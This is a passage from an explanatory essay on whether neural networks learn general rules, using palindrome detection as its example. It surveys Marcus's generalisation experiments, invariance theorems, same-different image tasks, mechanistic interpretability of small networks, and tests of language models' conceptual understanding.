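η(t − y)y(1 − y)h,

where η is a small constant that sets the size of the steps. The formula includes the right answer for this output unit and no other. For the last output unit, t is 0 for every even number, so training keeps pushing its output towards 0, whatever the other nine units are learning about copying. All ten output units do influence the hidden units they share, but Marcus found that this was not enough. There is a similar problem at the input. The last input unit is 0 in every training example, which makes the changes to its outgoing weights 0 as well, so they keep their random starting values.

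Marcus didn't think the network had reasoned badly, because "copy the first nine bits and write 0" fits the even numbers just as well as "copy all ten". People nearly always choose the second rule, though. The network trained on all 1,024 strings shows that the design can express copying, so his point was about learning.

In another experiment, which is closer to palindromes, Marcus first trained the network to copy all the ten-bit strings, so that every unit had been used, and then to reverse the strings for even numbers. It failed to reverse those for odd numbers. People who see WXH become HXW, and HKX become XKH, readily turn SOC into COS, although none of its letters appeared in the examples.

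Even infants seem to generalise in this way. Marcus and colleagues played seven-month-olds two minutes of three-syllable strings. Some infants heard syllable palindromes like "ga na ga", and others heard strings in which the last two syllables matched. The infants then heard both patterns in new syllables, and they looked longer towards the speaker when it played the unfamiliar pattern.

### Elman's reply

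In *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure* (1998), Elman replied that Marcus had tested the wrong kind of generalisation. An odd number activates an input unit that was never active in training, and Elman thought a network should fail in that case, as animals do. People cannot see infrared light, and cats raised without horizontal stripes fail to develop neurons that respond to them. The infants, however, already knew the sounds in the "new" syllables. A network could have the same advantage if its designer represented each word by a combination of features instead of by its own unit.

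Elman was more interested in generalisation to familiar words in new positions, which was also Phillips's standard. He trained a recurrent network to predict the next word in 1,000 simple sentences in which "boy" was never the object of a verb. After 10,000 training steps, the network still predicted "boy" as a possible object of "talks to", because "boy" had appeared in many of the same contexts as "girl", "Sue" and "Bob". After much more training on the same sentences, it stopped making this prediction.

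This shows that networks can fill gaps, but Marcus objected that Elman's task was different. Elman's network had to place "boy" in a category it had already learned. To complete a palindrome that begins with Y, a network has to output Y itself, and having learned that Y behaves like other letters doesn't help it select Y over Z. That learning could even make the task harder because, as Marcus pointed out, a network that produces identical patterns in its hidden units for "cats" and "dogs" can no longer recover which word it was given.

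Elman's point about features is harder to dismiss. Marcus replied that new items often have a new feature, and that if a carefully chosen encoding makes a network succeed, much of the success should be credited to the encoding.

### Why YY and YZ get the same rating

*Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper, 2021) proves a theorem about this kind of failure. Its main example is the set of two-letter words whose letters match. An earlier paper, *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize* (2016), showed that certain algorithms cannot extend such rules to new items unless they train on nearly all possible inputs.

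Suppose that the training data D consists of two-letter words without Y or Z, with a rating of 1 if the letters match and 0 if they differ. Let L(D, w) be the rating that the learner gives to a word w after training on D. Let τ be the operation that swaps Y and Z in the second position and changes nothing else, so that τ(YY) = YZ and τ(AB) = AB. The theorem has two conditions:

1. τ(D) = D, so the swap leaves the training data unchanged.
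2. L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w), so making the swap in both the training data and the test word leaves the rating unchanged.

It follows that

L(D, YZ) = L(τ(D), τ(YY)) = L(D, YY).

The learner therefore has to give YY and YZ the same rating, and one of them must be wrong.

The first condition holds because D contains no Y or Z. The second depends on the network and on how the letters are encoded. In one-hot encoding, each letter has its own input unit in each position, so a two-letter word has 52 input units, two of which are on. Swapping Y and Z in the second position only exchanges units 51 and 52. A feed-forward network's starting weights are drawn at random in the same way for both units, and training updates those weights by the same rule.

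Because the starting weights are random, one trained network may rate YY higher and another YZ, and the two outcomes are equally likely. If a network accepts YY with probability p, it also accepts YZ with probability p, so its average accuracy on the two words is (p + 1 − p)/2, or 50%. The same argument applies to longer strings, so a feed-forward network trained on six-letter strings without Y or Z will, on average, give the palindrome YABBAY and the non-palindrome YABBAZ the same rating.

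Suppose a person watches a row of 52 lamps. AA lights lamps 1 and 27, BB lights lamps 2 and 28, and so on. The person would soon guess that lamp 25 goes with lamp 51, but would have no way to guess this if someone had scrambled the lamps beforehand. A feed-forward network is always like the person with scrambled lamps, because it has no information about the order of its inputs. Its failure shows that it has not learned a general rule about letters, but nothing in its inputs indicated that units 25 and 51 stood for the same letter.

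Brugiapaglia and colleagues also state a version of the theorem for recurrent networks, which use the same input weights for both letters. As stated, this version cannot be true of every such network. Shared weights give Y the same internal code in both positions, even if that code is still random. A network that outputs the squared distance between the two codes would therefore give 0 for YY and a positive number for YZ. Sharing weights makes it possible to recognise new matching pairs, though training may not produce a network that does so.

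### How the encoding changes the result

Brugiapaglia and colleagues tested their predictions with feed-forward networks that had one to three hidden layers of 256 units. In each of 40 trials, they trained a network on the 24 matching pairs from AA to XX and 48 pairs of different letters. With one-hot encoding, the networks did not consistently score YY and ZZ higher than YZ and ZY. The same was true when each letter was represented by a random vector of 26 numbers at right angles to every other letter's vector, an encoding the theorem also covers.

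The theorem does not cover a third encoding, in which each letter switched on three randomly chosen units out of 26. The networks rated YY and ZZ higher on average than YZ and ZY, though they were far from giving 1 to every match and 0 to every mismatch. Y now shared units with letters in the training data, so the networks had learned something about how those units go together. LSTMs also rated the matching pairs higher on average, but by a smaller margin.

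Overlapping features help only with symbols that share them. Brugiapaglia and colleagues showed that it is still possible to construct two artificial symbols, α and β, whose codes are at right angles to the codes of all the training letters. A feed-forward network trained in the usual way would have to rate αα and αβ alike.

Another experiment used pairs of handwritten digits, where matching pairs such as 88 counted as palindromes. One network turned each image into ten probabilities, one for each digit, and a second network used these to judge whether the two digits matched. The second network trained on 2,400 pairs of digits from 0 to 7. It did extremely well on new images of those digits, but it did better on 8s and 9s when the first network had trained for one pass through its data instead of twelve. The better the first network recognised digits, the closer its output came to one-hot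 encoding, which removed the overlap that the second network needed.

### Shared weights and gradual novelty

In *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, Mitchell and Bowers (2021) solved Marcus's task without overlapping features by using a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in its input. When they trained it to copy the even five-bit numbers, the weights that copied the first four bits also copied the fifth. The network copied every odd number correctly, while a network with separate weights for each position copied 12% of them correctly.

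They also tested a version of the infants' task, where a network had to tell "wo fe wo" from "wo fe fe". For each of the 12 syllables in the vocabulary, the network received three digits showing where it occurred. In "wo fe wo", the digits are 101 for "wo", 010 for "fe" and 000 for the others. The network used the same weights for every syllable, so it could learn that 101 indicates the first pattern, whichever syllable it belongs to. After training on 32 sequences, it classified all four test sequences correctly, using only syllables that were not in the training sequences. Without the shared weights, accuracy was 45%, where guessing gives 50%.

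The same arrangement would work for longer palindromes. In abccba, the digits are 100001 for a, 010010 for b and 001100 for c. A string is a palindrome exactly when each letter's row of digits is a palindrome, so a new letter would give the network a familiar problem about 0s and 1s.

Alhama and Zuidema (2018), in *Pre-Wiring and Pre-Training*, approached the infants' task differently. Their recurrent network received syllables as phonetic features and had to predict the third syllable of each string. They added a delay line, a chain of units that keeps a copy of recent syllables for several steps. They also trained the network in 100 rounds, replacing two of the eight training syllables with new ones in each round. These replacements were meant to lead the network to a solution that also worked for new syllables.

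The network predicted new syllables with high accuracy on both patterns only when training combined the delay line with gradual novelty. With the delay line alone, it rarely got more than 12% right for the palindrome pattern, or 20% for the other one. With gradual novelty alone, it got close to 0% for palindromes and mostly around 20% for the other pattern. A network may therefore need both a way to keep earlier symbols available and a training history in which memorising particular symbols keeps failing.

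### "Same" and "different" in images

A similar dispute concerns networks that judge whether two shapes in an image are the same. Ducklings and bees can learn to do this. According to *Same or Different?* (Nautilus, 2021), Kim, Ricci and Serre found in 2018 that a convolutional network reached up to 75% accuracy on new pairs of irregular outlines, but did worse when the shapes were larger or farther apart. In 2020, Funke and Borowski got above 90% with a network of 50 layers, but did not test it on other kinds of images. Puebla and Bowers ran such tests in 2021, and found that drawing the outlines two pixels thick instead of one could reduce accuracy from nearly perfect to barely above chance.

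Convolution shares weights across positions in the image. This helps a network recognise a shape anywhere, but it does not compare one shape with another, so it did not solve the problem here. Puebla thought that convolutional networks were very unlikely to learn the relation by themselves. Funke warned against concluding that they could not, and Adam Santoro, a researcher at DeepMind, pointed out that networks can in principle approximate any function. He said the open question was under what conditions they would learn it.

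*Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (Gupta, Rane and colleagues, 2025) reports one such condition. The researchers used ten sets of images, each with its own type of shape, such as arrows or irregular polygons. After ordinary training on all ten sets, convolutional networks with two, four or six layers mostly performed at chance, even on new images of the same types.

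Gupta and colleagues then kept the designs and the images but changed the training method to meta-learning. Let θ stand for the weights and Lₜ(θ) for the network's error on shape type t. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the sum of the errors Lₜ(θ) small. Meta-learning instead tries to minimise the sum of

Lₜ(θ − α∇Lₜ(θ)),

which is the error after the network has taken one practice step on shapes of type t. Here ∇Lₜ(θ) is the gradient, which shows how the error changes with each weight, and α is the size of the step. The method favours starting weights from which a little practice on any type of shape leads to good performance.

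With this method, the six-layer network was almost perfect on all ten types. Gupta and colleagues then left each type out of training in turn and tested the network on it. Accuracy was about 95% or higher on all but three types, which were also the hardest for the larger networks that Puebla and Bowers had tested. Gupta's network did better than those networks on all three. The method lets the network learn from four to ten labelled examples before it answers, so the shapes were not completely new by then. Gupta and colleagues also report that large vision transformers pretrained on photographs had begun to generalise the relation, so meta-learning is not the only way to achieve this.

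### Whether the remedies build the rule in

Marcus would not have seen all of these successes as evidence against him. He accepted that a network could apply a rule to new items if it had built-in machinery for handling variables (placeholders such as the x in "copy x"). But he thought such a network would be carrying out a rule, so it would not show that minds can do without rules. One of his examples was a device that feeds a string, bit by bit, through a single connection with a weight of 1. It copies any string, but only because its designer has built the rule "copy each bit in turn" out of network parts.

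Mitchell and Bowers's second network treats all syllables alike because of its design, and would do so even with random weights. Its success with new syllables is therefore not evidence that it learned to ignore which syllables it was given. As with He and Wu's clocks, however, built-in structure does not rule out understanding.

A design that ignores which letters a network receives still leaves open every rule based only on which letters match, so the network must learn the right one from examples. Three syllables can match or differ in five ways: AAA, AAB, ABA, ABB and ABC. That allows 2^5, or 32, yes-or-no rules, and just one of them accepts all palindromes and nothing else. Six letters can match or differ in 203 ways, which allows about 10^61 such rules.

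People may also rely on structure they did not learn from the examples. Mitchell and Bowers imagine a copying task in which each position uses its own arbitrary symbols and the output scrambles their order, so that "!h*7@" becomes "8j?:y". People would find it much harder to generalise to a new symbol here. They do well on Marcus's version because they already recognise a 1 as the same digit wherever it occurs, which is roughly what shared weights provide to a network. Alhama and Zuidema similarly argue that infants in the laboratory already have a working memory and months of experience with speech, so it is unfair to compare them with a network that starts from random weights.

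Gupta and colleagues changed neither the network's design nor the images, so their results are harder to attribute to a built-in rule. Unlike ordinary training, their method grouped the images by type of shape. This grouping gives the network useful information, because the relation between the shapes stays constant across groups, but it does not specify the relation.

Infants' longer looks towards a speaker show that they can tell the two patterns apart, but they could do that without having learned a fully general rule. In Alhama and Zuidema's experiments, some networks with only the delay line also responded differently to the two patterns, even though they rarely predicted the right syllable.

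## What trained networks turn out to contain

Researchers can read every weight in a neural network, record every internal value, and change either to see what happens, whereas they can only guess at the method behind an infant's looking times. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to use this access to work out what procedure a trained network follows. For example, it could reveal whether a network that correctly labels palindromes stores them in a table or compares the two halves of each string.

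### The six-bit network of 1986

*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) uses palindromes to demonstrate backpropagation, an efficient way to calculate how each weight in a layered network affects the error. The network has six inputs, two hidden units and one output unit. Each hidden and output unit applies the function f(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) to the weighted sum of its inputs, giving a value close to 0 for very negative sums and close to 1 for very positive ones.

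The weights started as random numbers between −0.3 and 0.3. Training took 1,425 passes through all 64 six-bit strings. One of the hidden units ended up with these input weights:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 14.2 | −3.6 | 7.2 | −7.2 | 3.6 | −14.2 |
| Approximate ratio | 4 | −1 | 2 | −2 | 1 | −4 |

Mirror positions have weights of equal size and opposite sign. Measured in units of about 3.6, the weighted sum is therefore

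s = 4(x₁ − x₆) − (x₂ − x₅) + 2(x₃ − x₄).

In a palindrome, the two symbols in each bracket are the same, so s is 0. For 101101, the actual sum is 14.2 + 7.2 − 7.2 − 14.2 = 0.

This is the same binary subtraction as in the hand-built transformer from ETH Zurich. The place values here are in an unusual order and one is negative, but the test still works because both halves use the same ones. Mismatches in different pairs can't cancel, because 4 is more than 2 + 1 and 2 is more than 1, so s is 0 for palindromes and no other strings. For example, the non-palindrome 110100 gives 4 − 1 − 2 = 1.

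Two non-palindromes can have the same sum. For example, 100100 and 001000 both give 2. This doesn't matter, because the network only has to distinguish 0 from other sums.

The network needs two hidden units because the weighted sum s can be positive or negative. A single hidden unit's output always rises with its weighted sum, so the final output could only rise or only fall as that sum increased. The sums for all palindromes would then have to lie on one side of a threshold and the sums for all other strings on the other. No weights can achieve this. The palindromes 000000 and 100001 have sums of 0 and w₁ + w₆, while the non-palindromes 100000 and 000001 have sums of w₁ and w₆. Both pairs total w₁ + w₆, so one pair can't lie entirely above a threshold and the other entirely below it.

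The second hidden unit has almost the same weights with the signs reversed, so its sum is about −s. Both units have negative constants, which keep them mostly off when s is 0. The first turns on when s is positive and the second when s is negative. The output unit has a constant of 6.4 and a weight of −8.8 from each hidden unit. If both hidden units are fully off, the output unit's sum is 6.4 and it outputs 0.998. If one is fully on, the sum is −2.4 and it outputs 0.08.

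*Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, a longer account of this work, reports that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams tried strings of various lengths and were surprised that two hidden units were always enough. They found the solution more elegant than any they had considered. The networks they trained on parity also learned a method that was new to the researchers. In one network with four inputs and four hidden units, the number of hidden units that came on equaled the number of 0s in the string. The output unit then turned this count into "odd" or "even".

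### Thirty more starts, and no held-out strings

cybertronai's *Hinton Problems* (2026) is an online collection of reruns of 53 learning problems from Hinton's papers. One entry, *6-bit symmetry / palindrome detection*, repeats the palindrome experiment from 30 random starts, with up to 5,000 passes each. Twenty of the networks reached 100% accuracy, and 17 of those had the 1:2:4 pattern, although the largest weights were not always on the outer pair. In the other three, one of the ratios was between 1.3 and 1.6 instead of about 2.

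Those three networks are less strange than they look. Weights in the ratio 2:3:4 would also work, because no weight equals another or the sum of the other two. But 1, 2 and 4 have the smallest sum of squares of any weights that keep s at least 1 away from 0 for every non-palindrome, which may be why training usually finds this pattern.

Four of the ten unsuccessful networks stalled at 87.5%, the score for always answering "no". The other six stalled between 90% and 94%, with four to six strings wrong. The successful run that cybertronai describes in detail also stayed at 87.5% for most of its first thousand passes, then reached 100% at pass 1,061. The rerun used larger training steps than the 1986 experiment and coded the bits as −1 and 1, so its success rate may not apply to the original. Even so, a third of the networks in the rerun failed to learn a function that this design can express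 with only 17 adjustable numbers.

Both experiments used all 64 strings for training, so the perfect scores are not evidence of generalisation. The only evidence that the network compares the two halves comes from its weights.

In another experiment in the 1986 paper, Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network on 100 of 104 facts about who was related to whom in two family trees, and it got the four held-out facts right. Some of its hidden units came to represent a person's generation or branch of the family, which the inputs did not specify. The researchers said a network "knows" a fact if it completes the fact correctly, which is a purely behavioural standard.

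The palindrome network is less compact than it seems. A table of 64 yes-or-no answers takes 64 bits, so the network's 17 numbers take less space only if each needs fewer than four bits. The method is much more compact for longer strings. For 20-bit strings, it needs 45 numbers, or roughly 500 bits in total, while a list of all the palindromes takes 20,480 bits.

However, the six-bit network does not contain the method for 20 bits. It has no weight for a seventh input, and nothing in it specifies that the next weight should be 8. Anyone who sees 1, 2 and 4 can continue the series, but a network for eight-bit strings would need new training to set its weights. The network itself fails Levesque's criterion that a procedure should extend easily to inputs of any size, although the description of the network meets it.

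### A palindrome transformer with a repairable fault

*Monthly Algorithmic Problems in Mech Interp* (McDougall, 2023) is a collection of puzzles in which readers work out how small transformers perform simple tasks. McDougall also trained a two-layer transformer, with two attention heads per layer, to classify palindromes. Each input sequence has 20 symbols between a start marker and an end marker. Alejandro Acelas later used this transformer in a puzzle of his own.

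This transformer did not quite learn the function, because it misclassified certain sets of sequences. But according to Acelas, an analysis of its mechanism indicates that changing one of its four heads could make it perfect. For his puzzle, he set all the weights in that head to zero and asked solvers to choose new ones by hand, without gradient descent. To do this, they had to work out what the head should compute for the rest of the network.

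A network that stored its answers one at a time would probably need a separate correction for each error. In this network, a single head could fix all of them, which suggests that it uses a general procedure with a faulty part. Although this does not solve Kripke's problem, it gives some support to saying that the network recognises palindromes but makes mistakes.

Acelas presents the repair as a test of whether people understand the network. A solver could pass it without showing whether the network understands palindromes.

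### Modular addition as rotation

Freeborn hypothesized that networks usually learn patchworks. His main exception was a transformer that adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how such a network finds the answer.

They trained a one-layer transformer with weight decay on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Like Freeborn's example, it got the training pairs right long before it generalised to the others. Generalising took about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

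The network's method resembles adding hours on a 113-hour clock. It treats each number a as a rotation through the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number.

1. The network converts a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. It combines the two rotations, using cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and a similar formula for the sine.
3. For each possible answer c, it calculates cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 when c is the right remainder.
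4. It adds up these values for several choices of k and picks the answer with the highest total.

The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single value would be unreliable because some wrong answers score almost as high as the right answer, which scores 1. With k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998. But the same answer scores −0.99 with k = 35. If all five values count equally, its total is about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

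Nanda and colleagues tested this account by intervening on the network. Its performance fell to chance when they removed the five frequencies (the values of k) that it used, and improved slightly when they removed the other 95% of frequencies. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's final scores. Replacing the scores with this sum reduced the error on the test pairs, so the remaining 5% was apparently mostly noise.

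The network has more than 200,000 weights and a full table has only 12,769 entries, so the network's size could not rule out a table. In fact, the network began by memorising its training pairs, and researchers had to inspect it to establish that it later worked in another way.

Nanda and colleagues also tracked how well the network did with only the key frequencies and without them. The network first memorised the training pairs, then the rotation mechanism gradually formed, and finally weight decay removed what the network had memorised. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only in this last phase. For part of its training, the network contained a general procedure for addition but still gave wrong answers to most new questions, so finding a rule inside a network is not enough to show that the rule controls its answers.

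*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes the same task using two kinds of circuit, one that memorises and one that generalises, and hypothesises that other kinds have little effect on the error. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the network as a case study of how training can produce an algorithm.

*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention can add in a way that does not depend on these formulas. Because its own networks have attention, it assumes they use the rotation method.

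Networks trained to multiply modulo 113 at first seemed messier than those trained to add. When earlier researchers looked for rotations in them, they found a mixture of all the frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that this mixture appeared because the researchers used a mathematical tool suited to addition. Every number from 1 to 112 is the remainder when some power of 3 is divided by 113, so multiplying two numbers amounts to adding their exponents. For example, 81 is 3⁴, so 81 × 81 is 3⁸, which leaves a remainder of 7. When the numbers are reordered by exponent, the network's weights show a few clear frequencies, as they do for addition. An analyst who finds no compact rule may therefore have looked for it in the wrong form.

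### The dispute over Casper's network

When researchers choose tasks like modular addition, they usually know that the tasks have neat solutions. In 2023, Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher, published two trained networks and challenged others to work out how he had labelled the training examples and how each network worked. The first network classified images, and *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges: EIS VII* describes a solution for it that was later confirmed.

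The second was a one-layer transformer that labelled each pair of numbers from 0 to 112 as 0 or 1. On a grid of all 12,769 pairs, the correct labels form bars and regions with curved edges. The network labelled 98.6% of all pairs correctly, and 97.3% of those held out of training. Its behaviour alone would suggest that it had learned Casper's rule.

The two researchers who solved the first challenge thought the network had mostly memorised the shapes on the grid and filled in the gaps from nearby points. Attention did little, since the network still classified 92.7% of pairs correctly when they fixed each head's attention at its average. They could reproduce 97.4% of the network's answers using only whether each of two internal quantities was above or below a threshold. When they replaced everything their account treated as irrelevant with values from other inputs, about 94% of the answers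 stayed the same.

Casper accepted this as a solution but noted that they had not recovered his rule. He saw the result as evidence against the idea that neural networks generally contain neat programs, and thought researchers had encouraged this idea by choosing convenient tasks.

Another analyst later argued that the network did have a coherent algorithm. Each row of the grid follows one of six patterns, such as all 0s, or 0s up to some crossover point and then 1s. Groups of hidden units seemed to produce these patterns by marking everything to the left or right of a crossover point. With all but four of its 1,024 hidden units switched off, the network still gave the same answers as the full network on 98.7% of pairs. The analyst also built a transformer by hand to use the same algorithm, and it reproduced Casper's labels perfectly. But the analyst acknowledged that this did not show how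 the trained network worked, and was not certain that the explanation was right.

These two accounts match about the same share of the network's answers, so that measure does not favor either one. They may be partly compatible, since the analyst suggested that the network might use a general procedure for the rows but estimate the crossover points from nearby examples. Both sides agree that it did not learn the exact boundaries in Casper's rule. That would fit Freeborn's hypothesis, and it means a network can be right about 97% of new inputs without containing the rule that generated the labels.

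### A circuit that moves symbols by position

*Circuit explained* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2026) analysed a transformer whose task changed with every prompt. Each prompt defined some symbols and gave worked examples of functions that rearranged them. For instance, A might mean red, B blue and D pink, and "B S D" might give "pink blue pink". The function S outputs the colour of its second argument, then its first, then its second again, so the right answer for "A S B" is "blue red blue".

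They trained the network on 10,000 such prompts. On 2,000 new ones with different combinations of symbols and functions, it was right 94% of the time. Its attention heads carried out three steps:

1. They marked each colour in the worked example with the position of its symbol on the left-hand side. In "B S D", this gives third, first, third.
2. They marked each colour in the definitions with the position of its symbol in the question. In "A S B", red is first and blue is third.
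3. They matched the two sets of marks to produce the answer, "blue red blue".

The procedure is the same whichever symbols occur. The positions act as the kind of variables Marcus thought had to be built in, and the colours are their values. Tang and colleagues did not program this procedure, although attention is well suited to it. But all the symbols had appeared in training, so this was not Marcus's test, which uses unfamiliar symbols.

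To test their account, Tang and colleagues swapped the position marks for the two symbols in the question. As they predicted, the main output head shifted its attention to the other colour. The network's accuracy fell from 94% to 76%. Shuffling the marks at random did not have the same systematic effect. The swap changed only some answers because other heads had similar functions, and removing any single head made little difference. A second, larger network had a similar circuit and scored 96%.

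The procedure was general in some respects, but it depended on the order of the symbols. When Tang and colleagues wrote "S A B" instead of "A S B", accuracy fell to chance, because the network always treated the second symbol as the function. A person who understood the function would probably cope with this change in notation. Tang and colleagues also used simple linear classifiers to try to identify which function the network was applying from its internal values, but did no better than chance. They concluded that the network rearranges symbols without representing what each function means.

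### From a rule inside to understanding

When researchers find a compact rule for a function inside a network, the rule may exist only in their explanation. This is one objection to concluding that the network understands the function. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) distinguishes plausible explanations, which seem convincing to people, from faithful ones, which describe what drives the network's output. Early researchers treated attention patterns as explanations because they looked meaningful, but later work showed that researchers had to intervene on the network to find out whether those patterns affected its output.

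Patterns in a single part of a network can be especially misleading. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* that a transformer can process nested brackets correctly even when the attention in one layer is almost random. Whether the attention in one head looks orderly is therefore weak evidence of whether the network has learned a rule.

Explanations of trained networks are also hard to check, because nobody knows in advance what program a network has learned. *Tracr* (2023) addresses this by translating known programs into transformers. Analysts can try their methods on these transformers and compare the results with the original programs.

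The objection has less force against the 1986 network, because anyone can confirm with simple algebra that its weights separate the palindromes from the other 56 strings. The case for rotations in modular addition is nearly as strong, since removing them destroys the network's performance. The evidence for Tang and colleagues' circuit is weaker but still good, because their swap had the predicted effect on attention and part of the predicted effect on the answers. It is unclear which explanation of Casper's network is right, or whether both are.

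A network contains only numbers, and "subtraction" and "rotation" are human descriptions of them. But brain cells do not come with labels either, and we don't conclude that people cannot subtract. Rumelhart and colleagues had not thought of their network's solution before they saw it, so they can hardly have read a favourite idea into the weights. The multiplication network does show that whether a rule looks compact can depend on the analyst's tools, since its weights were the same before and after someone found the right way to describe them.

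A correct explanation may also hold for only some inputs. For another of his puzzles, Acelas trained a transformer to follow one rule on more than 99.999% of possible inputs, but gave it five hidden exceptions, each triggered by a pattern that about 10,000 inputs share. An analyst could describe the main rule perfectly and miss all five exceptions.

In another puzzle, a real version of the quindrome, Acelas trained a transformer to add short binary numbers but to perform a different, related task on longer inputs. Solvers have the weights but may run the network only on short inputs, and they must predict what it will do on long ones. The weights determine the answer, but solvers still have to work it out, and Acelas had made only preliminary attempts to do so when he published the puzzle.

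Even a complete and accurate explanation of how a network works would not settle for everyone whether it understands. The 1986 network could have some understanding of six-bit palindromes by Freeborn's standard, because its weights track the symmetry that defines a palindrome. It could not have any by Searle's standard, and perhaps not by Block's.

Halford and Wilson's standard, which requires answers to every question about a relation, shows another gap between containing information and using it. For the near miss 101100, an observer who knows the weights can work out from the first hidden unit's sum, 14.2, that only the outer pair differs. The network can't output this, because the hidden unit turns the sum into a value close to 1, as it does for many other strings, and the output unit then outputs "no".

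## What language models show when questioned

The 1986 network can only output a number for each six-bit string. A language model, a network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, can answer many kinds of questions about palindromes. It can define a palindrome, judge whether 101101 is one, fill the gap in 10?101, repair 101100 by changing one bit, and write a program that checks any string. These abilities nearly meet Halford and Wilson's standard for understanding a relation.

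*Self-Evolving Coding Rules for AI Coding Agents* (2026) includes two Python palindrome functions that a coding agent appears to have written. One checks in a single line whether a string equals its reverse, `string == string[::-1]`. The other builds the shortest palindrome that begins with a given string. It finds the longest palindrome at the end of the string, then appends the reverse of whatever comes before it. For 10110, it finds 0110 at the end and appends the remaining 1, which gives 101101.

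We would expect a person who could write the second function to pass any simple test on palindromes. But a language model can have one of these abilities without the others, so a good answer to one question may be weak evidence that it can answer the rest.

### Correct definitions, wrong applications

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) begins with the question of why exams work for people. An exam can test whether someone understands a concept with a tiny fraction of the possible questions, because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two will reveal the mistake.

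Let f be a person's interpretation of a concept, where f(x) is 1 if they accept x as a correct use of the concept and 0 if not, and let f* be the correct interpretation. A keystone is a smallest set of questions for which f* is the only interpretation, among those people actually have, that gives all the correct answers.

Suppose that people only ever misunderstand palindromes in two ways. Some think that only the first and last symbols have to match, and others think that the two halves only need equally many 1s. Both groups would accept 110101, which is not a palindrome. Anyone who rejects it must therefore have the right interpretation, so this single question is a keystone. But the program that compares position totals also rejects 110101, because its totals are 3 and 4, and it still wrongly accepts 110100. The program passes the test because its error is different from the two that people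 make in this example.

Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages of the same name. They conclude that exams designed for people are valid tests of language models if the models misunderstand concepts only in ways that people do.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports tests of seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to classify examples of each concept, produce examples that met certain constraints, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit. After defining a concept correctly, the models still got about 28% of the classifications wrong, where guessing would get 50% wrong, and failed 40% of the tasks in each of the other two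 categories. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then recognised that it did not rhyme.

Mancoridis and colleagues also checked whether the models had consistent misunderstandings. Each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then classified it in a separate conversation. The two answers contradicted each other about 11% of the time, with rates from under 2% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. A person who is wrong about how many syllables a haiku has would still approve of their own haikus, so a consistent misunderstanding doesn't explain these contradictions. The researchers attribute them to conflicting ideas of the same concept, but some could be slips in writing, like a misspelling that the writer notices on rereading.

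*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply. If so, a correct definition doesn't show that a person understands the concept either. The post's author doubts that people would do as badly as the models, but the study did not measure how often people who define these concepts correctly misapply them. The author also complains that the study doubled some of its error rates, reporting the 28% for classification as 0.55 so that guessing would score 1. The complaint is fair as a point about clarity, but the post also halves the other two rates, which the study had not doubled.

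Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated the first objection. They tried stricter keystones, which required several correct classifications as well as a definition, but models that passed did only modestly better on further questions. The study had no human comparison, so it can't establish that people never show this pattern. It does give good evidence that when these seven models defined a concept correctly, the definition was a poor guide to whether they could apply it. Newer models have since replaced them, and their rates may be very different.

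*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) compares people and models on puzzles that require inferring a rule from coloured grids. Both gave an answer and stated their rule. Among correct answers, the stated rule was not the intended one in 5% of cases for people (122 of 2,334) and 19% for models (158 of 844). A correct answer was therefore weaker evidence of the intended rule when it came from a model. The stated rule may also differ from the process that produced the answer.

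### Letters hidden inside tokens

*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) argues that language models can explain principles they cannot reliably apply, because explanation and execution depend on separate, uncoordinated pathways. For tasks about letters, a simpler possible cause is that the model does not receive the letters.

Most language models receive text as tokens, which are often several letters long. A common method for choosing tokens starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text, so frequent words become single tokens and rarer words remain in pieces. The model receives a code for each token, and the code for "level" doesn't show that the word has five letters or that they mirror each other. If "racecar" arrives as "race" and "car", the model needs the spelling of both pieces before it can compare the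 ends. Similarly, a person who hears an unfamiliar word can't tell whether it is a palindrome without knowing how to spell it.

Engineers can give a model text as single characters instead of the usual longer tokens. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) attributes models' ability to handle such input to a process that rebuilds whole words internally.

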